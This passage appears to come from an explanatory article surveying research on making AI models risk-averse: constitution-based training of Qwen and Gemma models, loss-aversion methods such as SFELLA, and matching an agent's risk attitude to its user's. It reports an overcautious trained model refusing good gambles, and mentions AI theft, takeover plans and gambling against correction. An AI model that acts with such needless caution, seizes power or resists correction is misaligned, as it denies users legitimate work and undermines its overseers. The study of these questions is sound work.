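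They did this with two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, and compared the students with models trained directly on Zhang's questions. In the original format, the students were competitive at all stakes. The researchers then changed the format, for example by stating the odds in words or requiring the model to act through a software tool. In these tests, the best students based on the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the directly trained models. With the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

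In the constitution, statements about what the model is like worked better than procedures for it to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than the wording. The Gemma students barely changed during about the first two million tokens and then improved sharply. In the original format, they eventually matched their teachers, while the average Qwen student improved much less.

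The largest student, based on Gemma-4-31B, became too cautious. On gambles where a CARA agent would be nearly indifferent, it answered without calculating and chose too cautiously every time. This kind of error could make an AI refuse good opportunities or prefer a small, safe theft to an honest wage. However, the test itself has problems measuring excessive caution. One question meant to measure it offers a choice between an 82% chance of $749 and a gamble with an 80% chance of at least $1,810 and a 6% chance of $10.50. In the answer key, the second option counts as too cautious, although it averages $1,670, compared with $614 for the first, and a risk-neutral agent would also choose it.

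All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to larger, later ones, which Dhoot and colleagues describe as the largest consistent side effect. A short-sighted AI may be less likely to pursue a long-term plan to take over, but it would be harder to motivate with deferred bonuses. If it discounted future income by 50% a year instead of 10%, the five-year payment of $633 would have to rise to almost $3,000. Power-seeking changed only modestly, and scores on a test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'.

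### Loss aversion across several goals

A designer can also use loss aversion to stop an agent from sacrificing one goal for another. Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas did this in *Using Soft Maximin for Risk Averse Multi-objective Decision-Making* (2022). A strict maximin rule looks only at the goal on which an option does worst. Their softer rules count every goal but give bad results extra weight. The most successful, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), transforms the score x for each goal and adds up the results:

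f(x) = ln(1 + x) for gains
f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) for losses

Suppose a cleaning robot can score 10 for cleaning and −3 for breakages by working fast, or 4 and −0.5 by working carefully. Adding the raw scores favours working fast, by 7 to 3.5. SFELLA transforms each score before adding, which gives fast work 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7 and careful work 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the robot works carefully.

Smith and his colleagues compared SFELLA with a method that sets a threshold for the safety goal. SFELLA learned faster on three of four tasks and did equally well in the end. It also performed better when they changed the scale of the goals. This is useful in practice because a fixed threshold can become far too strict or too lenient when the scale changes. In a foraging task, SFELLA did about as well as another method that uses exponential functions. When the researchers added a resource that never ran out,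 SFELLA collected more of it and did only slightly worse on the other goal. These tests used small simulated worlds, so they are weak evidence of how SFELLA would work in a language model. *RVPO* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by penalising differences between an answer's scores on several rewards, so that a high score on one is less likely to offset a low score on another.

In SFELLA, each further unit of loss reduces utility by more than the last, whereas in prospect theory it reduces utility by less. If a designer applies SFELLA's function to individual outcomes, the agent will prefer a sure loss of 2 to an even chance of losing 4 or nothing. This loss aversion therefore does not create the incentive to gamble against correction that the 1992 formulas do. But the agent still depends on its designer to list the right goals and to set the zero point for each. If nobody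 lists preventing breakages as a goal, the robot has no reason to avoid them.

### Whose attitude to risk

When an AI acts for someone else, that user may not want it to be cautious. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán distinguish two ways of seeing such a system. If it is a proxy for the user, it should learn and adopt the user's attitude to risk. If it is closer to an off-the-shelf tool, developers can give it a fixed attitude and let users choose a product that suits them. They also warn that an agent matched to a reckless user could endanger others, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when its gambles go wrong. Developers may therefore need to limit the range of attitudes an agent can adopt.

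Adjusting a model's attitude to risk is technically possible. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) tested showing a model examples of someone's choices and asking it to follow the same attitude, as well as fine-tuning models on such choices. Finding out the user's attitude is harder, because choices are an unreliable guide to it and the same person may be cautious with savings and bold in a career.

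An AI can in principle be risk-averse and still match its user's attitude to risk, because the two concern different people's resources. Dhoot and colleagues wrote constitutions under which the model is cautious with its own money and follows a user's preferences with the user's money. In their tests, the trained caution carried over more weakly to a user's money than to the model's own, which arguably fits the constitutions. But a user's instruction to take risks should not extend to risks that fall on other people. An investor may reasonably want an agent to accept a 10% chance of losing the investor's savings, but that does not entitle the agent to accept the same chance of damaging a power grid.
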